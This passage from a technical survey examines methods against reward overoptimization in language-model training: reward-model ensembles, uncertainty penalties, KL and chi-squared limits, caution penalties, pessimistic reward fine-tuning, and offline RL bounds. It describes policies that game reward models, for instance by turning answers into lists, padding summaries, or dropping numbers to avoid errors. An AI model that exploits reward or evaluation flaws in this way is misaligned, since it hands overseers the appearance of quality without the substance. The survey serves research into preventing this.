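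Taking the minimum score leaves no λ to set, but the rule becomes more pessimistic as models are added. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 below, and the lowest of ten 1.54 below.

### Putting the scores on a common scale

Most reward models learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability that a person prefers response y to response y′ to be σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Because only the difference matters, adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one prompt changes none of its predictions. Training therefore leaves this constant arbitrary, and it can differ between models and between prompts. *Helping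 or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that these offsets make the minimum and the median of several models' scores meaningless.

Suppose one model scores response P at 0.5 and response Q at −0.5, while a second scores P at −1 and Q at 1. The second model has the larger gap between its scores, and the minimum favours Q, by −0.5 to −1. Now add an offset of 1.5 to both of the first model's scores and 11 to both of the second's. The first model now gives 2 and 1, and the second gives 10 and 12. The gap between each model's scores is unchanged, but the minimum is now 2 for P and 1 for Q, so P wins. The second model's scores are now too high to set the minimum, so they no longer affect the choice. The median of a larger ensemble has a similar problem, because it mostly depends on the models with middling offsets.

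The offsets also distort the variance penalty. With λ at 0.5, Q has the higher penalized score before the shift (−0.03 against −0.53), but P has the higher score after it (−2.0 against −8.6). Only the ranking by mean is unaffected, because the offsets add 6.25 to both responses' means.

Eisenstein and colleagues remove the offset during training. For each pair of a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, they add a small multiple of (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))² to the loss. This pushes the two scores to sum to roughly zero, so every model centres its scores on the same point. A multiplier of 0.01 was enough in their experiments. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, uses the same penalty and calls it a crucial step that practitioners often overlook. If the reward models are already trained, subtracting each model's average score over a sample of ordinary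 responses to the prompt can have a similar effect. Models trained on ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem.

### The case for ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of whether ensembles reduce overoptimization in language models. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labelled the comparisons used to train the proxy reward models and later scored the results. The optimized language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million.

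Each ensemble had five members, all fine-tuned from the same language model, which had been pretrained on general text. They learned from the same comparison labels on 46,000 prompts and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so in one version of the experiment the researchers deliberately mislabelled 25 percent of the comparisons.

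The first experiments used best-of-N with N as high as 12,500. The ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. A percentage gain in reward depends on where the score's zero lies, so these figures are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much the answers improved. The shape of the curves is clearer evidence. Under the minimum and the variance penalty, the gold score did not decline as N grew. Under the mean, it eventually fell when the labels were noisy.

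Overoptimization was harder to prevent in policy training, where both pessimistic rules reduced it but did not stop it on their own. Coste and colleagues also had to add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With the pessimistic ensembles, a small penalty weight of 0.01 prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing the gain from training. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which eliminated a significant part of that gain.

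They also tracked how much the five models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, maximizing the mean increased the variance about 2.5 times, while a penalty with λ = 0.1 held the increase to about 20 percent. The penalty therefore kept the policy among responses on which the models agreed. A wide range of λ values gave similar final scores. Ensembles of four models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model added little.

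### Where diversity comes from

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether ensemble members that share a pretrained model differ enough for their disagreement to reveal mistakes. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which controlled the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully and writing factually accurate news summaries.

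On familiar data, the 25 largest Reddit models performed almost equally well, agreeing with human preferences 71.4 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when one of them was used to choose the best of 64 summaries. That model gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for random summaries. Other models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, which is 89 percent of the apparent gain, and models from different runs scored them at 2.35, which is 76 percent. Even the lower percentage may overstate the real improvement, since all the models learned from the same human comparisons.

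Ensembles with varied pretraining also produced better results. The next table shows how often a response chosen by the largest reward models beat one from the starting policy, as evaluated by an even larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
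| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The plain mean beat the minimum in every pairing here. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean did not improve on it, although the pessimistic rules did slightly better on summaries when the reward models were small. The mean also beat the minimum on the design tasks of the previous section. At moderate levels of optimization, then, much of an ensemble's benefit comes from averaging, which cancels independent errors without any penalty for disagreement.

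Varied pretraining mattered most when the policy could move far from the reference policy. In dialogue training with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the weight of the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's score for the resulting policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when training used a single reward model, and from 1.50 to 0.04 when it used the mean of five reward models fine-tuned with different seeds. With the mean of five reward models pretrained with different seeds, the score fell only from 1.75 to 1.22.

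### Flaws that every member shares

The researchers then read what the trained policies wrote and found five patterns that the ensembles did not prevent. In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists. In the human comparisons, about 8 percent of responses were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few specific claims is less likely to be wrong.

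Such a flaw can arise with summary length, for example. People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, so every reward model learned to associate length with quality. The comparisons contained few summaries as long as those the policy eventually wrote, so the models had too little data to learn where the association ends. They all extrapolated it in the same direction, and because they agreed, the optimizer received a high score with no penalty, as with response C in the example.

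According to Eisenstein and colleagues, this is a known weakness of ensembles. Disagreement can be a good guide to uncertainty for inputs that are hard to classify, but it tends to understate uncertainty for inputs far from the training data, which are the inputs an optimizer moves towards. A penalty on disagreement can also steer the search towards errors the models share, because those are the only large errors it doesn't penalize.

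### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues conclude that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-N and, when combined with a small KL penalty, prevent it in policy training, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. These conclusions differ partly in emphasis, since both groups found that ensembles beat single models and that policy training could still overoptimize them.

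The more important difference is how each study judged its policies. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model's score was the true objective by definition. If that model scored long answers too highly, a policy that wrote longer answers would have looked like a success. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and examined the text their policies wrote. They also scored the policies with the larger reward model, which was trained on the same comparisons as the proxies, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. PaLM 2's scores revealed more reward hacking, so an evaluator trained on the proxies' own data can hide the problem.

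The kind of label error probably matters too. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which gives the models no consistent wrong rule to learn. The flips do increase disagreement, which started much higher in the noisy experiments, so there was more of it to penalize. Human errors, however, can follow a pattern. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) describes an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries. Labellers under time pressure seem to have favoured summaries that copied from the article, because copying was a quick sign of accuracy, and the resulting model copied the opening sentences. Five reward models trained on those comparisons would probably all have favoured copying.

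The two groups also measured policy training differently. Coste and colleagues followed the scores during a run. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight until it had roughly converged, which gives the optimizer more time to find a flaw. They did this because a policy in the middle of a run may not yet have found the best-scoring responses at its distance from the starting policy.

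Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion is safer to rely on when choosing a safeguard, because real training uses human labels and has no gold model. Coste and colleagues' experiment still shows that ensembles can remove much of the error that members make independently.

### How closely disagreement tracks error

Before either of these studies, Gleave and Irving had measured whether disagreement indicates error. They trained a reward model on a full set of human comparisons of summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from those predictions, so they knew the correct probability for every comparison. They ranked the comparisons once by how much the ensemble's members disagreed and once by how wrong the ensemble was.

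The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 models, disagreement explained only about 13 percent of the variation in error (the square of 0.36). When the researchers used disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, the resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

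The ensemble's predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that when it gave a summary a 70 percent chance of winning a comparison, people preferred that summary about 70 percent of the time. An ensemble can be well calibrated and still estimate uncertainty poorly, because calibration averages over many comparisons and most of the uncertainty in this task came from the judges, who often disagree about which summary is better. A designer who checks only calibration could easily conclude that the uncertainty penalty works even if it doesn't.

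A simplified calculation shows why adding members helps so slowly. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 1. Disagreement measures only the individual part, so adding members improves the estimate of an error that averaging already largely removes. Gleave and Irving suggested that thousands of members might give adequate estimates, but in this calculation disagreement among thousands of members would still not measure the shared part.

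Gleave and Irving suspected that the correlation was weak because every member started from the same pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer human labels when it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members similar. In later experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, models from different pretraining runs disagreed more and made better ensembles, which supports this explanation. However, Gleave and Irving measured the correlations on a single summarization task, and they may be higher on other tasks.

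### Cheaper ways to estimate uncertainty

Diversifying an ensemble with five pretraining seeds requires five complete pretraining runs, so ensembles of large reward models normally vary only the fine-tuning. Even these ensembles take several times as much compute as a single model. In Fu and Xue (2026), *UMM-RM*, an ensemble of four models with 1.1 billion parameters took about four hours to train, compared with one hour for a single model, and 4.04 times as long to score a batch of responses. The extra scoring time recurs throughout policy training, when all the models must also fit in memory.

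An ensemble needs less memory and computation if its members share most of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three scoring layers on a single language model and used the minimum of their scores. Policies trained this way got gold scores similar to those of policies trained with three complete reward models. The researchers chose three members partly because they read earlier work as showing no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gap between three and four. As in Coste and colleagues' experiment, the main limitation is that a gold model defined success. The test shows that shared layers can match an ordinary fine-tuning ensemble, which was already the less diverse kind.

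Other researchers give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a common network. This saves memory, but every response still has to pass through every adapter. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the repeated scoring by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model. They use its embedding e, the list of numbers that the network computes for a response just before the final layer turns it into a score. The uncertainty of a response is

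U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e),

where M summarizes the embeddings of all the training responses and b sets the level of confidence. The formula gives low uncertainty in directions where the training embeddings are plentiful and high uncertainty elsewhere.

Suppose an embedding has two components, and the training responses varied widely in the first but hardly at all in the second, so M is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. A response with the embedding (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, while one with the embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b.

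Unlike disagreement, this estimate can flag a strange response even when every model in an ensemble would give it the same wrong score. But it can also miss errors. If the first component mostly reflected length, a summary that doubled it to (2, 0) would still have an uncertainty of only 0.2b, however little the extra length was worth. The formula also accounts only for errors in the final layer, not in the embedding, and the supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network.

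Zhang and colleagues also apply the uncertainty to the policy as a whole rather than to each response. Penalizing each response separately assigns every response its worst plausible reward, even if no single plausible reward function would score all of them that low. Their method finds the plausible reward function under which the policy does worst overall, and trains the policy to do better under that function. They prove that this is less pessimistic than separate penalties, and report improved results on dialogue and summarization.

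Fu and Xue copy parts of a language model into eight "experts", train these together on human comparisons so that they can specialize, and then take a weighted average of their parameters. The result is one ordinary reward model, which takes about twice as long to train as a standard one but scores responses just as fast. It may gain some of the stability of averaging, but because it produces only one score, there is no disagreement to penalize as a sign of uncertainty.

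### What newer tests add

The experiments from 2022 to 2024 are old for language model research, and most used proxies with no more than about 3 billion parameters. Newer work supports some of their findings, but the most important one is still untested at scale.

Fu and Xue's results are consistent with the plain mean performing well. They trained policies on their merged reward model and on ensembles of four, then had the language model GPT-4.1 nano compare the answers. Their best version won 22.0 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on the mean and lost 17.6 percent, with the rest tied. It won 23.9 percent and lost 13.7 percent against the variance penalty, and won 28.3 percent and lost 11.5 percent against the minimum. The mean was the strongest opponent of the three rules, and it beat a version of their own method trained with fewer active experts. Overoptimization also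 persisted with the merged model, whose gold score still declined after its peak. This evidence is limited because the reward models were weak. In a separate test on helpfulness comparisons, a single reward model built from the same 1.1-billion-parameter base agreed with people only 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

*RewardUQ* covers a much wider range of model sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. It compares ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian final layer whose uncertainty formula closely resembles that of Zhang and colleagues. Each method gives every response an interval of plausible scores. A prediction counts as confident when the two responses' intervals don't overlap, and methods rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident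 mistakes.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the underlying network frozen did much better when that network was already a reward model, fine-tuned on about 26 million comparisons, than when it was a general language model. The benefit of larger models tapered off, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. That explanation is not settled, because when they examined two sizes more closely, they found the smaller model slightly overconfident in its high-confidence predictions.

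If every ensemble member starts from the same good reward model, as advised, they can all inherit its mistakes, a risk that *RewardUQ* could not detect. Varied pretraining helped Eisenstein and colleagues because it reduced what the members had in common. *RewardUQ* tested the methods on a fixed set of comparisons and deliberately left out policy training, so its ranking shows which uncertainty estimates are informative before an optimizer starts exploiting their errors. A designer would still have to train a policy to find out whether the estimates remain informative afterwards.

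## Limiting how far a language model moves from familiar responses

Errors that reward models share do not show up as disagreement among them. A chatbot's designer can also watch for responses that are far from the kinds the reward model learned from, which is another sign of trouble.

The designer can either limit how far the whole distribution of responses moves from that of the starting model, or subtract a penalty from the score of each unfamiliar response. The two methods can give very different results, because a limit on the whole distribution may still allow a few very strange responses among many ordinary ones.

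### What a KL penalty limits

Policy training usually looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where r(y) is the reward model's score for response y, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that π produces. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at 0.5, one extra point of reward makes a response about 7 times as likely relative to the others. With β at 0.05, the factor is almost 500 million.

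Best-of-N stays fairly close to π₀ without any penalty. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

which is 5.24 nats for N = 512. The formula follows from ranks. If no two responses have the same score, a response that outscores a fraction u of all responses becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely, and the average logarithm of that factor over the winners is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Doubling N adds only about 0.7 nats. Policy training has no such ceiling. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, measured a divergence of 192.6 after training a summarization model without a penalty. Best-of-N would need about 10⁸⁴ samples to move that far.

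A small KL divergence can still hide a large change. Suppose one response in a million exploits a flaw in the reward model, and training raises its probability to one in ten while scaling all the others down equally. The divergence is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats.

Best-of-7 moves about as far, at 1.09 nats, yet it makes no response more than seven times as likely. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the change in probability, so it would be only a little larger if the response had started out much rarer. Raising the response from one in a trillion to one in ten would give a KL divergence of 2.44 nats.

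The penalty prevents this only if β is large compared with the reward model's errors. If all other responses have equal scores, the flawed one reaches a probability of one in ten once its score is 11.6β higher than theirs. With β at 0.05, that takes an overestimate of only 0.58 points, and an overestimate of 1 point gives the flawed response more than 99 percent of the probability. A larger β would hold back the flawed response, but also a rare and excellent one just as much, because the formula distinguishes responses only by their score and starting probability.

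### When reward errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that a KL penalty can fail when the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as x grows. If the scores for the starting policy's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

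The proof constructs such a policy by picking a high threshold t and giving the responses that score above it a total probability of c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average score by at least about c, however high t is. Suppose c is 10 and the original model's chance of scoring above t is t⁻³. With t at 1,000, the policy produces responses above the threshold 1 percent of the time, which raises the average score by about 15 points with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.15 nats. With t at 100,000, it produces them 0.01 percent of the time, for the same gain with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. If the chance of a score above t were instead e⁻ᵗ, which is light-tailed, both policies would gain 10 points with a divergence of about 10 nats.

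If the true value of responses is light-tailed, a policy very close to the starting one has nearly the same average true value, so the proxy score can grow without limit while the responses get no better. This part of the argument doesn't require the errors to be independent of true value. It also doesn't prove that training will find such a policy, and according to the paper, the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

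A bounded reward rules out this failure, but clipping the scores can cause another. In the paper's example of a stock-trading agent, real financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipped rewards would give the agent the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

The researchers also checked whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores were roughly normal, which means their tails were light. Its scores on strings of random tokens gave ambiguous evidence about heavy tails. The researchers then searched directly for a high-scoring string. The best one scored 2.24 against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced this string 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from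 the Llama model, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, and the distribution of scores is indirect evidence about whether the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are also independent of true value. The paper proves that weakening the KL penalty then raises true value without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. Overoptimization in ordinary reward models therefore needs another explanation, and the researchers suggest that error and value depend on each other.

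In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for responses with a true value below −1 or above 1, but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 for those between −1 and 1. The proxy's errors average zero at every true value and have light tails. Even so, nearly all very high scores come from responses in that middle range, so selecting for higher scores cannot push the average true value above 1.

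### A stricter limit on the whole distribution

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) limits selection with a different measure, the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) over the responses that π produces, minus 1. Because it has no logarithm, large increases in probability raise it far more than they raise the KL divergence. Raising the one-in-a-million response to one in ten gives a χ² divergence of about 10,000, while best-of-7, which had almost the same KL divergence, gives 2.8.

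A designer who knows the root-mean-square error of a reward model's scores on responses from π₀ can also use this measure to limit how much the model overestimates a policy's average value. If the error is ε, the overestimate is at most ε√(1 + χ²) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-N with N = 512, this limit is 16ε.

In the worst case that Huang and colleagues construct, best-of-N loses at least about 0.17ε√N of true value, which is 3.8ε for N = 512. The loss comes from the kind of error that Ma and Zhao identified, which is serious but rare in random samples. Here the error is an overrated response with a probability of at least 3/N, so N draws include it more than 95 percent of the time.

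One method draws N responses and selects among them by rejection sampling, which accepts each candidate with a chosen probability, to limit the selected responses' χ² divergence from π₀. Its performance provably does not decline as N grows, provided that the reward model's average squared error on π₀ is small.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) calls this method overly conservative because a limit on the distribution treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. The limit restricts a somewhat unusual but better response just as much when its score is reliable.

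### Penalizing unfamiliar responses one at a time

Yu and colleagues' alternative, caution, lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses without changing the distribution. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that trains a network to predict some feature of each situation and rewards an agent for reaching situations where the prediction is poor. Caution instead subtracts the prediction error from the response's score.

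The method starts with a finished reward model and freezes it. When that model reads a prompt and a response, its tenth layer produces a list of numbers, T(x, y), that represents them. A small second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same numbers, P(x, y), by training on ordinary responses from the language model. The predictor should be accurate on familiar kinds of response and inaccurate elsewhere. The score for selection is

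r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

and best-of-N picks the response with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much work as computing the reward.

Yu and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and values of N up to 512. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They then tested selection on new GSM8K problems, the harder math problems in MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They measured the true objective by checking the answers. The table gives accuracy at N = 512, with the best accuracy at any N in brackets.

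| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward model minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

At N = 512, caution added 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 9.3 on BigBench-Hard. The paper's figure of a 15.5 percent improvement on GSM8K compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at N = 512. The table shows a small decline from peak accuracy on GSM8K and a large one on BigBench-Hard, although the text describes accuracy as rising steadily with N.

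Selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model's score, worked better on both of the harder sets. On BigBench-Hard, the response that the reward model scored highest among 512 was almost always wrong, so giving the score any weight made the choice worse. The penalty alone selects the most typical response, as measured by the reward model's features. This works when typical responses are often right, but it would tend to select a wrong answer on a problem where the language model usually makes the same mistake. A designer who finds that the penalty does better alone should replace the reward model, since the penalty contains no information about which answers are correct.

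Some of the improvement also comes from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a fixed format, and in one example the reward model ranked a long, wrong response without that format first among 1,000 candidates. Caution moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but not all follow the format, so the penalty helps by filtering out those that don't. Discarding misformatted responses and running ordinary best-of-N on the rest would be a useful control. If that gave most of the gain, the designer wouldn't need a predictor.

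The choice of features to predict made a large difference. Yu and colleagues also trained a predictor to match a network with random weights, as an older form of curiosity does. On GSM8K at N = 512, the best accuracy was 74.9 percent with random features and 81.0 percent with the reward model's features. Random features can register any change in the text, including changes that don't affect the score. The reward model computes its score from its own features, so the score is more likely to be unreliable when those features are unfamiliar. But the penalty can miss a strange response if its features in the reward model are similar to those of ordinary responses.

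Low training error is a poor guide to a predictor's quality, because a predictor that is also accurate on unfamiliar responses gives them no penalty. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features about twice as closely in training, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4 to 80.2 percent with them, compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent with smaller ones.

The formula and the reported results seem to use λ differently, which matters to anyone reproducing the method. In the formula, λ = 1 gives the reward and the penalty equal weight, since both have been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The results label λ = 1 "Caution Only", so the experiments apparently used (1 − λ) times the reward minus λ times the penalty. At the best setting of 0.8, the penalty would then have four times the weight of the reward.

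Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting where the reward model errs only along unfamiliar directions. Real reward models can also err along familiar directions, as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where they were biased toward longer summaries.

These results support only part of the criticism of the distribution-level χ² method. In Yu and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K, caution resisted overoptimization better than the χ² method, and combining the two was about as stable as caution alone. They also object that the χ² method struggles to beat best-of-N at its best value of N. But finding that value requires the true objective, so a method that stays safe at any N is useful to a designer who doesn't have it. The χ² method also has a guarantee that holds for any pattern of errors whose average square is small enough, whereas caution's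 guarantee depends on where the errors lie. Xu and colleagues tried to include the χ² method in their tests but dropped it after a poor result, because they could generate only 64 samples per prompt and the original work had used 8,192.

### Making the reward model pessimistic before training

Xu and colleagues retrain the reward model, which both kinds of caution described so far leave unchanged. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), is meant to produce a reward model that an optimizer can maximize without any KL penalty.

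PET resembles conservative objective models, which lower the proxy's predictions wherever gradient ascent ends up. Here the optimizer is best-of-64. At each step, the algorithm selects the best of 64 responses by the current reward model, then adjusts that model to lower the winners' scores relative to those of ordinary responses from a reference policy. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons. In symbols, training minimizes

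E_best[r(y)] − E_ref[r(y)] + βL(r),

where E_best is an average over the winners, E_ref is an average over the reference policy's responses, and L is the loss on the human comparisons. In this formula a larger β means less pessimism, because the model has to fit the comparisons more closely.

The main experiment used 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts. Xu and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a larger language model to judge how often the policies' summaries beat human-written ones. The table gives these win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

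| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| After PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a useless policy, while the PET model produced the best of the four. A large KL divergence therefore does not always indicate failure. Adding a KL penalty to the PET model lowered the score by 4.8 points, which suggests that the two safeguards together restricted the policy too much.

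However, PET without a KL penalty beat the ordinary method with one by only 0.6 points. The ordinary method was already safe in this test, so there is stronger evidence that PET can replace the penalty than that it should. In direct comparisons with six alternative policies, PET's won 50.1 to 72.0 percent of the time.

In a second test, models had to write positive continuations of film reviews, and PET scored 98.3 percent against 91.8 percent for PPO with a KL penalty. The true objective was positive sentiment alone. With no penalty to keep the text close to normal writing, a high score doesn't show that the continuations were sensible reviews.

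PET also raised the best-of-N win rate from 32.0 to 39.2 percent at N = 64. This is weak evidence about overoptimization, because the ordinary reward model's win rate was highest at N = 128, the largest value tested. PET may simply have produced a better reward model.

The accompanying theorem applies to best-of-N, not PPO. It shows that selection with the PET model does nearly as well as best-of-N with any other reward model, if the human comparisons cover the responses the other model would select. The theorem assumes that the class of reward models includes the true reward, and its margin of error contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. When R is 5, the margin exceeds the whole range of rewards even after a million comparisons.

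Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, also adjust the proxy to work against the policy, but they do so throughout policy training. Their main method, P3O, uses a preference model, which predicts how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Unlike a single score per response, this model can represent circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

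Pessimism about comparisons can lead a policy to give responses that nobody has evaluated. Suppose response 1 always beats response 2 in the data, which contain nothing about response 3. The policy has to do well against any opponent, under the least favourable preferences that fit the data. If it always gives response 1, an opponent can answer with response 3, which always wins in the worst case. The policy can guarantee itself a 25 percent chance of winning by giving responses 1 and 3 half the time each. Gupta and colleagues fix this by restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover, so that the best policy is to always give response 1.

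In practice, the opponent is a moving average of the policy's own earlier versions. Each training step moves the policy towards responses that the preference model rates above the opponent's. It also adjusts the preference model to rate the policy's responses lower, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions on the original data from changing much. A variant called PRPO does the same with a reward model.

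The paper describes these methods as relying on pessimism instead of KL regularization, but both objectives still contain a KL penalty on the policy. The language-model experiments left out the explicit restriction to covered responses because the starting policy was already similar to the source of the data. They therefore test the adversarial preference model more than the restriction.

The experiments trained a 770-million-parameter policy for summarization and an 8-billion-parameter one for helpful dialogue. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the results. On summaries, P3O won 63 percent of comparisons against REINFORCE, a standard policy-training algorithm, which used an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On dialogue, it won 54 percent against REINFORCE but only 33 percent against Nash-EMA, which uses a preference model without pessimism. Nash-EMA wrote much longer answers,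 and P3O did much better against it when Gemini judged conciseness as well as helpfulness.

The generated responses are stronger evidence. REINFORCE turned nearly all of its dialogue answers into lists, a habit that ensembles had failed to prevent, while P3O and PRPO stayed much closer to the proportion in the human data. This is probably because the human comparisons gave lists no clear advantage, so the adversarial model could stop scoring them higher without fitting the data any worse. In summarisation, REINFORCE's outputs became too long, while those of P3O and PRPO settled at about the average length of the summaries people had preferred. REINFORCE had these problems even though it stayed closer to the starting policy in KL divergence than either P3O or PRPO.

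## What pessimism guarantees when learning from a fixed record of decisions

The chatbot experiments treated each response as a single decision, but a doctor who treats a patient over several days makes a sequence of decisions. Reinforcement learning covers such problems. At each step, the learner observes a state (the patient's readings), takes an action (a treatment) and receives a reward (a number that scores the result). The goal is to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

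In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a record of earlier decisions and cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains that patients, students and customers are hard to simulate accurately, and that experimenting on them can do harm. The true objective is the total reward a policy would earn, and the proxy is an estimate of that total from the record. Several theorems bound how much a pessimistic learner can lose by relying on the estimate.

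### One decision

Suppose a hospital must choose one of 51 treatments, each of which either succeeds (1) or fails (0). Its record contains 10,000 trials of treatment A, with a success rate of 0.60, and one trial of each of the other fifty, which all have a true success rate of 0.3. On average, 15 of those fifty trials succeed, giving 15 treatments a perfect record. The chance that none succeeds is 0.7⁵⁰, or about one in 56 million, so a hospital that picks the treatment with the highest average will almost certainly choose one that works half as often as A.

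The hospital can instead subtract a margin from each average, as in the earlier example of the 1,000 designs. Hoeffding's inequality supplies one. For results between 0 and 1, the average of n independent trials misses the true mean by more than t with a probability of at most 2e^(−2nt²). To be 95 percent sure that all 51 margins hold at once, the hospital gives each treatment an equal share of the remaining 5 percent and solves for t:

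t = √(ln(2 × 51/0.05)/(2n)) ≈ 1.95/√n.

Treatment A then has a lower confidence bound of 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. A treatment that succeeded in its only trial has a bound of 1 − 1.95 = −0.95, so the hospital chooses A. The margin grows slowly with the number of treatments the bounds must cover at once. With 51,000 treatments, the 1.95 would rise only to 2.70.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a longer record does not fix the problem with picking the action that has the best average. For any record of at least 500 decisions, there is a problem where the best action makes up more than 90 percent of the data and this rule still loses almost 0.3 on average.

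The margin also delays the discovery of better treatments. A new treatment would have to succeed 22 times in a row to overtake A. If one of the fifty worked 90 percent of the time, the hospital would need about 38 trials at that success rate before selecting it, and it can't run new trials when learning from a fixed record.

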